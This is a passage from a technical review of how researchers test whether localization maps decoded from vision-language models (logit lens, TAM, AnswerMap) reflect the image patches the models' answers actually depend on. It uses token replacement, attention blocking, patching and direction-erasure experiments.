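Once the map is a training target, the method needs boxes or masks and is no longer zero-shot in that sense. Automatic annotation moves the supervision to the model that produces the masks. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the human masks with masks from SAM3-I, a segmentation model that follows text instructions. Qwen2.5-VL trained on these masks reached 69.6%, an improvement less than half as large as the one from human masks. SAM3-I itself scored 71.7%, so a user who has it and only wants masks doesn't need the trained VLM.

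Training with Logit Lens Loss also changes the map's value as evidence. If an ordinary VLM has a good map for "cat", its training on text has somehow led it to represent the cat at the cat's patches. The map is informative because that training didn't explicitly require this. After training with this loss, we would expect a good map whether or not the model had represented the cat that way before.

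The loss applies to the last layer's output at image positions, which makes this problem worse because no later computation uses that output. The model could learn to produce the right words there without using them in its answers. The map would then be a separate output, much like one from an added segmentation module. The improved pointing suggests that the training also affects computations the answers depend on, but it doesn't show that a particular answer depends on the patches in its map.

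Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's losses may partly teach the model to express what it already represents in a form that the unembedding matrix can read. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens change very little from layer to layer, and that most are readable with a better decoding method. The cosine map's higher score on the original models also suggests that the logit lens missed information that was already there. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue instead that information about each patch spreads out as image and text tokens mix, and that their losses keep it in place. But in prompts that put the image first, the question can't mix into the image tokens.

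The training transfers to new kinds of object, which suggests that the model doesn't merely memorize where to display the training words. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested Qwen2.5-VL, trained on RefCOCO with the angular loss, on 50 ImageNet classes. Twenty-four of these classes, including goldfish, grand piano and lemon, have no counterpart among COCO's 80 classes.

| Cosine map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26 classes related to COCO | 24 other classes |
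|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.8% | 33.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.6% | 35.2% |
| With the angular loss | 62.4% | 51.6% |

The figures are mIoU. The gain on the unrelated classes is nearly as large as on the others, so the training seems to teach a general link between image tokens and words. The training data had no goldfish masks, so the model must already have been able to recognize a goldfish for its patches to move towards "goldfish". A good map for such a class is better evidence of what the model already knew than a good map for "cat".

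A map from the fine-tuned model is evidence about that model, so someone who wants to explain an answer from the original Qwen2.5-VL needs a map from the original, even if the fine-tuned copy gives a sharper one.

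## Testing whether the answer depends on the mapped patches

A model may answer without using the image tokens from which a researcher reads a word. *Encoded but Unused* gives the example of a VLM that is shown a red traffic light and calls it green. If "red" can be read from the light's patches, a map for "red" will mark the right place even though the model answered "green".

If an answer depends on a group of patches, replacing those patches' tokens with something uninformative should change the answer, while replacing the same number of other tokens should not. Other tests block later positions from attending to the patches, or remove one word's direction from the image tokens.

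### Wrong answers despite readable evidence

*Encoded but Unused* measured how often VLMs fail to use readable information by testing LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, a probe (a small trained classifier) checked the model's internal state for signs that the model had located the object and that the correct word ranked above its alternatives, such as other colours, at the object's image tokens. The probe found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

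A probe can detect evidence that isn't there, so the study also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the model had the evidence. It added noise to the object in each picture and ran the probe again. Let m be the share of errors for which the probe finds nothing in the original picture, and n the share for which it finds nothing after noise is added. The study assumes that when evidence is absent, the probe finds nothing at a rate of at least n. Evidence can then be absent in at most m/n of the errors, so the model had it in at least 1 − m/n of them. The lower bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

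The study then increased the attention that text tokens paid to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence, but only 12% of the others. The difference supports the idea that the model encoded the information but did not use it. But about three-quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so too little attention to the object is at most part of the explanation.

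The probe is also more sensitive than an ordinary word-probability map. For LLaVA, it ranked cases with evidence above cases without it 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier based on the highest word probability, the quantity such a map shows. A weak map therefore doesn't rule out that the model had the information.

### Replacing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA 1.5 uses the tokens of small objects by removing them from its input. They chose COCO photographs with fewer than four annotated objects, one of which covered 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels and was the only one of its kind. VLMs sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from a desk. To exclude such cases, the researchers covered each small object with noise and kept only the 4,318 photographs in which the model then failed to identify it.

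They replaced the chosen tokens, between the adapter and the language model, with the average image token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Image tokens usually have much larger norms than text tokens, so this average is closer than a zero vector to what the language model normally receives.

They asked for a description of the image, asked whether the object was present, and asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" for 100 images. The table shows the share of initially correct responses that became wrong.

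| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Integrated gradients estimates each token's importance by adding up the gradient of an output, here the logit for "Yes", over a series of steps from an uninformative input to the real one. The model's answers depend more on the tokens on and around the object than on a slightly larger number of tokens chosen by integrated gradients, and far more than on random tokens. The comparison with integrated gradients is fairest for the yes-or-no questions, because Neo and colleagues used a yes-or-no question to rank the tokens.

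The LLaVA figures are less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. For descriptions and yes-or-no questions, every percentage matches a whole number of images out of 39, or out of 41 for random tokens. The results therefore seem to come from about 40 images, and a rate of 33.3% could easily have been 20% or 50% with a different sample. But a second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same pattern, and its yes-or-no figures match a larger sample of 488. Replacing the object's tokens changed 28.5% of its correct answers, and replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised this to 86.5%. Replacing the 40 tokens chosen by gradients changed 26.6%, and replacing 40 random tokens changed 0%.

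### Why the best mask may not be the best map of use

In every image that Neo and colleagues kept, LLaVA missed the object when noise covered it in the photograph. But when they replaced only the object's tokens, LLaVA still mentioned the object in two-thirds of its descriptions, probably because CLIP's encoder had already spread information about the object to nearby tokens. The model therefore also uses information from outside the object's outline.

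A map can score lower on segmentation even though removing its patches disrupts descriptions more often. A map that marked exactly the object and its adjacent patches would have an IoU of about 12.6/33.4 = 0.38 with the object's own patches, while a map that marked only the object would score 1. But removing the first map's patches causes more than twice as many failures in descriptions as removing the second's.

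The effect is smaller for larger objects. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the test in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* on 2,248 objects that covered an average of 8% of LLaVA's image tokens (about 46). They counted a token as part of the object if its patch contained even one pixel of the object, so partly covered patches can't explain why the models could still identify some objects. The table shows how often each model included the object when listing what was in the picture.

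| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Random 8% of tokens | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.1% |

Replacing only the object's own tokens causes 68–84% of the loss caused by replacing them along with their neighbours. In Neo and colleagues' descriptions, the share was 46%. The lower share makes sense because a small object has more neighbouring patches relative to its size.

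In the second row, replacing the inside of an object while keeping its outermost tokens makes almost no difference, so the edge is usually enough for the model to name the object. The models could presumably also manage with some of the inside tokens if the edge were missing, so the inside isn't irrelevant in general. When patches carry overlapping information, testing them one at a time can make all of them look unimportant, so it is better to remove the whole marked region at once.

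### Deleting the region that a map marks

In both token-replacement studies, the researchers chose the patches from human annotations. A good map would mark many of the same patches, but neither study tested a particular map. *AnswerMap* (2026) comes closer to doing so by taking several maps, deleting the part of the picture that each one marks, and asking the question again.

The test converts every map to an 8 by 8 grid and paints the eight highest-scoring cells grey, which removes 12.5% of the image. It uses only questions that the model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered correctly with the whole image. The questions come from TextVQA, which covers text in photographs, and GQA, which covers objects, attributes and relations. The table shows how often the answer changed.

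| How the map scores each region | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap: the model judges strips of the image shown alone | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion: effect of hiding one cell | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM: image tokens compared with an answer word | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

TAM is the closest of these to a word-probability map, because it projects image tokens onto a word from the answer through the model's output layer. Deleting the regions it marks changes four times as many TextVQA answers as deleting random regions, so the answers depend on the places it marks. Jiang and colleagues' maps come from a different method and might do better or worse.

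Deleting TAM's region leaves two-thirds of the TextVQA answers unchanged. Some may stay the same because the model can answer from the rest of the picture. But deleting the same number of cells chosen by occlusion changes 48.8% of the answers, so TAM must often miss cells that matter. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it chooses cells by the effect of hiding them.

TAM's result on GQA is much weaker, partly because many of the answers are "yes" or "no", which don't correspond to anything visible at a patch. Without those questions, deleting TAM's region changes 13.9% of answers, compared with 5.6% for random cells. This fits the logit lens's poor results on questions about attributes and relations.

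Replacing pixels with grey changes what the image encoder sees and so affects tokens all over the image. This tests whether the answer depends on that region of the photograph. Replacing tokens after the encoder tests only whether the answer depends on the tokens at those positions, because information that has already spread to other tokens remains. Blurring TAM's region on TextVQA gave almost the same result as greying it out (32.7%), so the unnatural look of grey squares probably doesn't explain the effect.

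*Saliency-R1* (2026) uses a more gradual test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It deletes 5%, 15% and 30% of the image's pixels in order of their score and measures how probable the model's original response remains each time. It also adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image. Deletion shows whether the model needs the marked region, and insertion shows whether that region is enough. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if a picture shows two identical cups, marking one of them may be enough for the answer "cup", but deleting it won't change the answer.

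To test a word-probability map, a researcher could replace its 40 highest-scoring tokens with an average token and count how many correct answers change. Replacing random tokens is a necessary control but a weak one, because they are scattered and rarely remove a whole object. A stricter control would replace tokens in the same arrangement elsewhere in the image.

### Blocking attention from the patches

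Token replacement shows that information matters but not how it reaches the answer. Attention blocking leaves the tokens unchanged and sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that information can't pass directly from one position to another. Neo and colleagues used it on LLaVA 1.5 with their open questions. They stopped the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, from attending to different sets of image tokens. In the table, 1.00 means no loss of performance and 0 means every answer became wrong.

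| Tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other image tokens | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position seems to use the rest of the image in the early layers and the object mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking its attention to the object's tokens and their neighbours in every layer reduces performance by only about a third, whereas replacing the same tokens made 86.7% of the answers wrong. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position indirectly. The question's text tokens are the obvious candidates for passing it on, because they can attend to the image and the last position can attend to them.

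Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked both routes by stopping every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA, performance fell most when they blocked the early-to-middle layers, which come before the layers where Neo and colleagues found the largest effect. Information about the object may therefore reach the question's tokens first and the last position later. In InternVL3.5, blocking the middle and later layers had the largest effect.

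A model may normally use a route even if blocking it causes only a small loss. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show this with patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They run the model on two images with the same question but different answers, then copy some of the vectors from the second run into the first. If the model switches to the second image's answer, it was using information in the copied vectors.

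With Neo and colleagues' questions, copying the question's text tokens in every layer switched only 3.3% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers (2 of 61), so the model evidently got the object from the image tokens. Blocking the last position from attending to any image token still didn't lower accuracy, because the question's tokens also held the information and the model used them instead. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and copied in only the text tokens from the normal run, 81.9% of the answers were still correct. Patching is therefore needed to show which tokens a model normally uses, since blocking only shows which ones it can do without.

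The route from image to answer also depends on the question. When Salazar and colleagues asked where one object was in relation to another, copying the text tokens switched 91.4% of the answers. The information moved from the image tokens to the text tokens in the middle layers, and changing the image tokens after that no longer affected the answer. This is a problem for maps that use a word's highest probability across all layers, because the peak may come from a layer where the image tokens no longer affect the answer. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made the model rely more on text tokens to name objects, so a test should use the same prompt as the answer it is meant to explain.

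In long descriptions, small details seem to depend more directly on their own patches than the main subject does. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) blocked InternVL2-76B's generated words from attending to the image, so information about the image could reach them only through the prompt's tokens. In one example, the model still described a black cat in a sink but no longer mentioned the toothpaste and mouthwash beside it. Across 80 photographs, the objects in the new descriptions matched those in the original ones with an F1 score of 0.4. F1 combines the share of original objects that remain with the share of mentioned objects that were in the original. Allowing access to the image in layers 20 to 40 raised the score to at least 0.75, close to the score of about 0.8 that the method gives when blocking has little effect.

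### Erasing a word from the image tokens

Replacing a token removes everything it holds, including colour, texture and position, so it can't show whether the word decoded from the token in particular affects the answer. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing this by removing only one object's direction from the vector of every image token.

They first run the object's name through the language model and take the vector t at its last token from a chosen layer. For each image token k whose dot product with t is positive, they compute

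k′ = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, this removes the part of k that points along t. For example, if k = (2, 1) and t = (1, 0), then k′ is (0, 1). Jiang and colleagues used α = 3.5 for LLaVA, which would give (−5, 1) in this example, so the edited token points away from the object's direction. They used α = 1.5 for InstructBLIP.

The models captioned 5,000 COCO photographs, and the edit was then applied to the objects they had mentioned, one at a time. It removed 86.0% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions and 83.3% from InstructBLIP's, but only 6.9% and 16.2% of the objects that were really in the picture.

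The high removal rates are good evidence that the direction affects the output. The effect is also fairly specific, because removing all the hallucinated objects in an image together barely changed the number of correctly mentioned objects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they have a weaker presence in the image tokens.

Hallucinated objects may also disappear easily because their names were only slightly more probable than some other word. In that case, many small changes to the image tokens might remove an invented chair from the answer. Subtracting the direction of an unrelated word would show how much of the effect is specific to the object.

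The low removal rates for real objects suggest that the model also represents them in other ways. A person may still be present as "man" or "skier" after the edit removes "person", and a cat may be recognizable from features that don't point along the direction for "cat". The edit may also come too late in LLaVA, where it changes the image tokens at layer 19. By then, the prompt's text tokens may already contain information about the object. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because InstructBLIP kept 83.8% of real objects even though the edit came at layer 1.

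The low rates may also partly reflect the choice of settings. Jiang and colleagues looked for the layers and α that removed the most hallucinations without reducing the number of correctly mentioned objects. They didn't look for the settings that best remove real objects, so a different edit might remove more than 7%. Increasing α alone wouldn't solve this, because high values made the captions nonsensical.

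The experiment is also only indirect evidence about the maps. The vector t comes from a middle or early layer, whereas a word-probability map uses the word's vector in the unembedding matrix. The experiment also doesn't show whether the patches that a map marks matter more than the others, because the edit changes every image token. A researcher could test this by editing only the marked patches' tokens, then only the remaining ones, and comparing how often the object disappears from the caption.

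iLens, the decoding method by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, includes a way to edit individual tokens. It blocks out the content before the chosen token and measures the log-odds S of a word in the answer, where S = log(p/(1 − p)) and p is the word's probability. If g is the gradient of S with respect to the token, the edit is approximately

change in token = (S* − S) · g / ‖g‖²

This is the smallest change that should move the log-odds to a target S*, assuming the log-odds change linearly. S* corresponds to a probability of 0.01 for removing a word and 0.99 for adding one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues put the edited token back into the ordinary model, with all attention restored, and measure how the output changes.

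The edit may succeed on the isolated path but fail to change the real answer, because the ordinary model can still draw on every other token. In tests that included computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, these edits shifted the models' output towards the new word more than edits based on other decoding methods did. But adding a word shows only that the model can respond to it at that token. Testing whether the original answer depended on a word there requires removing that word and checking whether the answer changes.

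## Checking whether correct localization goes with correct answers

A map can mark the right place when the model's answer is wrong, or the wrong place when the answer is right. To count how often each happens, we need a rule for when a map is correct, such as its highest-scoring cell lying on the object, and we need to choose in advance which word to map. The choice of word matters most when the answer is wrong. If a model calls a cat a "dog", the map for "cat" tests whether the image tokens contained the correct answer, while the map for "dog" shows where they match the wrong one.

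### Four combinations of map and answer

| Map | Answer | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The answer depends on the marked patches, or the picture is easy enough for both to succeed separately |
| Right | Wrong | The model didn't use the information, or the question needs something the map doesn't show |
| Wrong | Right | The model used other patches, context or a common answer, or the decoding method missed what the patches hold |
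| Wrong | Wrong | The image tokens lack the information, or hold it in a form the map misses |

We can test whether correct localization goes with correct answers by comparing the share of correct answers when the map is right with the share when it is wrong. The rate at which both are right isn't enough, because it can be high even if the two are unrelated. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 maps and 80 of 100 answers right, and the two are unrelated, we would expect both to be right for 64 questions. The answer would then be correct for 64 of the 80 right maps and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Both shares are 80%, so knowing that the map is right doesn't help predict whether the answer is. A difference between the shares would show only a correlation, because a large object in the centre makes both tasks easier.

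Published rates of disagreement between answers and localization are high, though they come from written locations and attention rather than decoded maps. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, tested seven VLMs that answer a question and mark the objects supporting the answer. Up to 50.82% of correct answers had no support from the marked objects. In one condition of *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 58.7% of answers were correct, but the answer and its grounding were both correct in only 9.0% of cases. Across the study's visual conditions, the model gave 39.3% of its correct answers before it had received the evidence they required.

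Some questions, such as whether the day was rainy, are about the whole scene and have no correct region to mark, so the count should exclude them. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found scattered attention in about 22% of LLaVA 1.5's correct answers, mostly to questions of this kind. In about 15% of the 100 wrong answers the study examined, attention formed one tight cluster on the relevant object, but the model answered that the object was absent.

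When both the location and the answer are wrong, the answer may still follow from the location. *Loc3R-VLM* (2026) describes a model that estimates a viewer's position in a three-dimensional scene before answering. Some of its wrong answers would have been correct if the viewer had been at the position it estimated.

### Naming an object and giving its box

Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter for naming an object and for writing the coordinates of its box. They used 50 COCO photographs, each with a copy from which they had removed the object. They ran the model on both versions, copied one head's output from the original run into the other, and measured how much of the correct response this restored:

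mediation fraction = (P_removed − P_patched) / (P_removed − P_original)

P is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct response a higher probability. If perplexity is 6 with the object removed, 2 with the original and 5 after copying one head's output, that head's mediation fraction is (6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 0.25.

Most heads scored close to zero. The important ones were mainly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA 1.5 and 16–22 of InternVL3.5. Only two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL3.5 were among the ten strongest for both tasks. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks depend on largely different heads.

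The separation is weaker than this suggests. In LLaVA-7B, the 50 strongest heads for each task have 20 in common. The language model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share two or three. Removing the heads that matter for naming also greatly reduced box accuracy, so the model seems to identify an object before it determines its extent.

In a second experiment, which separates the tasks more clearly, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the image tokens before passing them to the language model. In the table, box accuracy is the average success rate at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

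| Image tokens | Objects named, LLaVA-7B | Box accuracy, LLaVA-7B | Objects named, InternVL3.5-8B | Box accuracy, InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 58.1% | 35.3% | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled within the object | 58.4% | 35.3% | 83.2% | 37.7% |
| All shuffled | 62.4% | 1.9% | 81.2% | 4.7% |

Both models name objects about as well after all the tokens are shuffled, even though shuffling would presumably scramble any map made from them. A correct name is therefore weak evidence that the model has located the object.

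These results also suggest how a model can give a wrong answer even when its map is good. The decoded map comes from the same image tokens that the attention heads read. If the heads for one task fail to pick up the information in those tokens, the model can get that kind of answer wrong without the map getting worse.

### Answering questions about relations

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods to compare how well models locate objects with how well they judge the relation between them. Its 614 photographs show pairs of objects, such as a mug to the left of a chair. The models had to give a bounding box for each object and choose the relation from four options.

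The ten strongest heads for locating and the ten strongest for relating have three heads in common in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and two in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The top 50 for each task have only three to seven in common, compared with about two or three expected by chance. This is less overlap than between the heads for naming and locating. But locating and relating aren't independent, because removing the heads that matter for boxes also greatly reduced accuracy on relations.

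Precise localization mattered little for answering questions about relations. When Liu and colleagues replaced one object's tokens with an average token, Qwen2.5-VL's box accuracy for that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on relation questions fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. The LLaVA results are less informative because the 7-billion-parameter model answered 24.8% of the relation questions correctly, which is about chance.

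Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a coarse layout but not exact boundaries. The block of identical average tokens may have shown where the object was, and the other object was still intact. Preventing later tokens from attending to the object's positions in every layer hurt performance more, which fits this explanation. So for questions about relations, it makes sense to judge a map by whether it marks the right area rather than by its IoU.

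Training a model to write more accurate bounding boxes may not improve its internal localization. *VIGOR* (2026) tests whether a model's attention lands on the right evidence for each concept it mentions. Three methods of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL for grounding raised its pointing accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

### When spatial information reaches the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed the spatial information inside ten VLMs to see when their answers would change to match. They asked the models which quarter of a photograph contained an object and gave four lettered options. The earlier *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) had found that VLMs store an object's location as a direction in the vector of the word for that object.

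For each quarter, Wang and Xu averaged the vectors at the object's word in the question. At a chosen layer, they then changed the vector h to

h′ = h + 5 × (average for the target quarter − average for the true quarter)

They counted how often the model chose the target letter and subtracted the rate they got by adding a random vector of the same length. In layers 0 to 8, the effect was close to zero in every model, although location information was already present. The effect appeared in the middle-to-deep layers, for example around layer 12 in Janus-Pro-7B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

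The prompt mattered as much as the layer. The table shows the effect in percentage points for five models, each at the layer where the prompt asking for a visual description had its largest effect.

| Model | Answer with only the letter | Think step by step | Describe where the object is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0 | 10.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0 | 16.4 |
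| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0 | 40.3 |

The test compares the probabilities of the four letters immediately after the prompt, when a model that is about to reason would normally write something else, so the zeros don't show that step-by-step reasoning erases the location. In InternVL3-8B, the change still raised the target letter's logit, but not enough to make it the top choice. Wang and Xu also let three models reason first and measured the effect just before the answer letter, where it was again positive. In full step-by-step responses, steering towards wrong quarters lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in the models that otherwise reasoned adequately.

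Janus shows the opposite problem. Its letter scores changed the most, but the accuracy of its full responses stayed the same. An effect on the next token therefore has to be checked against the complete answer.

Wang and Xu changed vectors in the question, so they didn't test whether the patches in a decoded map affect the answer. However, their results show that finding information at one layer isn't enough to conclude that it affects the answer from that layer.

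### Where words decode for real and invented objects

The position of a decoded word can help show whether an object is real. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs. In layers 20 to 27, the model's attention to the image was about the same whether it named a real object or an invented one.

Applying the logit lens to the patches that received the most attention revealed the difference. For a real suitcase, these patches decoded to "suit" and "lug", apparently the starts of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a phone that wasn't in the image, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that didn't decode to "phone".

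Wang and colleagues flagged an object as invented if none of the three patches the model attended to most while writing the object's name decoded to a similar word. This gave an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses the word's probability anywhere in the image. A peak in a decoded map is therefore more informative when it lies on patches the model attends to while writing the word.

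### AnswerMap and its two tests

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, makes a map from a VLM's answers instead of its internal vectors. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows the model one strip at a time. For each strip, it prompts the model to say whether the object or description is present, then applies softmax to the logits for "yes" and "no" to get the probability of "yes".

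A cell's score is the probability for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. If a row gets 0.9 and a column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for hiding one cell at a time.

Multiplying row scores by column scores creates false peaks when there are two matching objects. If one is at the top left and the other at the bottom right, the top-right and bottom-left cells also score highly. The strips can also cut an object into pieces that are hard to recognize.

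The first test prompts the model to point at the object and checks whether the map scores highly there. AUC is the probability that the map ranks the cell the model points to above a random cell. The standardized score is the map's value at that point minus the map's mean, divided by the map's standard deviation. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on 800 descriptions from RefCOCOg.

| Map | AUC | Standardized score |
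|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 1.36 |
| TAM | 0.693 | 0.77 |
| Gradient-based relevance | 0.656 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 1.04 |
| Random | 0.486 | −0.05 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | −0.22 |

TAM, the method here most similar to a word-probability map, scores well above chance, but its result isn't strictly comparable because the model first named the object and TAM then explained that name. AnswerMap also has an advantage, since its strips and the pointing task both use direct questions to the model about the same description.

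The two locations can agree and both be wrong. Agreement can also be low because the model points inaccurately. Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM, placed its point inside the true box for only 46.7% of descriptions, partly because many of its responses contained no usable coordinates. The score-weighted average position in its AnswerMap was inside the box 57.7% of the time.

The second is the deletion test. Removing AnswerMap's top cells changed about half of the correct TextVQA answers, and removing TAM's changed about a third. Some questions can be answered without the image, so the study also deleted the whole image. Deleting only AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers that had changed when the whole image was deleted, and 22.0% of those that hadn't.

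A map can pass the deletion test even when the answer is wrong. On POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, deleting AnswerMap's region reversed 41.0% of correct "yes" answers and 69.5% of "yes" answers about absent objects. Deleting random regions reversed 1.4% and 11.2%, respectively. The wrong answers also depended on particular parts of the image, perhaps because something there looked like the absent object.

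### Applying the tests to a decoded map

Both tests need only small changes for a word-probability map:

1. Choose the word and make the map. For a yes-or-no question, use the object's name rather than "yes".
2. Ask the model to point at the object, and convert the point to a cell, allowing for any cropping or resizing.
3. Count how many of the other cells score lower. If 546 of the other 575 cells in LLaVA's grid do, the AUC for that image is 546/575 = 0.95.
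4. Score the same point on a map from a different photograph. Because objects tend to be near the centre, this control may score above 0.5.
5. Delete the top 72 cells, which are 12.5% of the grid, and ask the original question again. Use only questions that the model first answered correctly.
6. Repeat the deletion with 72 cells in the same arrangement elsewhere in the image.

The pointing test should use a model that points reliably. LLaVA-7B is a poor choice because its box accuracy is low, so a disagreement could easily come from an error in the location it writes.

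Neither test uses the true location, so sorting results into the four combinations requires an annotated mask. If a map lies on the true object, but the model points elsewhere and its answer stays the same after the marked region is deleted, there is no evidence that the model used that region. If the map misses the object but passes both tests, it may correctly show the region behind a mistaken answer.

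### Unexpressed knowledge or unused input

A correct localization map with a wrong answer has two competing interpretations. The model may encode the answer but fail to output it, or the image encoder may have supplied the information and the language model failed to use it.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first interpretation in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They showed ten VLMs objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Small classifiers could identify the colour from early layers almost equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". In nine of the models, they copied image-token vectors from a normal picture into the run on the altered one. This switched 51% to 84% of the answers to the usual colour, so the image tokens affected the output.

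Attention gives similar evidence. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that deeper layers attend more to the annotated evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer is wrong. In an example from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to all five circles of an altered Audi logo but answers "4". The real logo has four circles, so the model may have registered the extra one and still given the usual answer.

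"Knowledge" may still be too strong a word. The researchers gave the probe in *Encoded but Unused* both the object's location and the correct attribute, whereas the model has to find the object and choose the attribute itself. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also found that evidence for the correct answer was readable in intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers.

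Maps from CLIP and LLaVA are nearly equal in quality, which supports the second interpretation, since the encoder alone could account for most of that quality. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) likewise found that CLIP gives the language model information it can readily use. But when they limited the exchange of information between patches in the encoder, the language model largely made up for the loss, so it can add to what the encoder supplies.

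Models may also use information from the encoder. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder was the main source of information about the order of objects in a picture. This information also appeared in background tokens, so a map of the objects alone would miss some of it. Strengthening it across all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about COCO scenes.

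Schaumlöffel and colleagues reached a different conclusion about position. In LLaVA and InternVL, they found that a token's place in the grid was hard to read from the encoder's last layers but became readable again inside the language model. Both studies could be right, since they used different models and one measured the order of objects while the other measured the position of each token.

For wrong answers, a researcher can compare the encoder's patch-contribution map with the VLM's own map. If both mark the right place, the VLM's map shows that the information was still present in the image tokens, but not that the language model used it.

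Deleting the marked patches can then show whether the information reached the output. Suppose a model calls a red traffic light "green", giving "green" a probability of 0.60 and "red" 0.30. If deleting the light's patches lowers "red" to 0.05 and a matched deletion elsewhere doesn't, the patches were supporting the correct answer, but "green" had more support. If "red" stays at 0.30, the model probably wasn't using those patches to support "red", although other patches may hold the same information.
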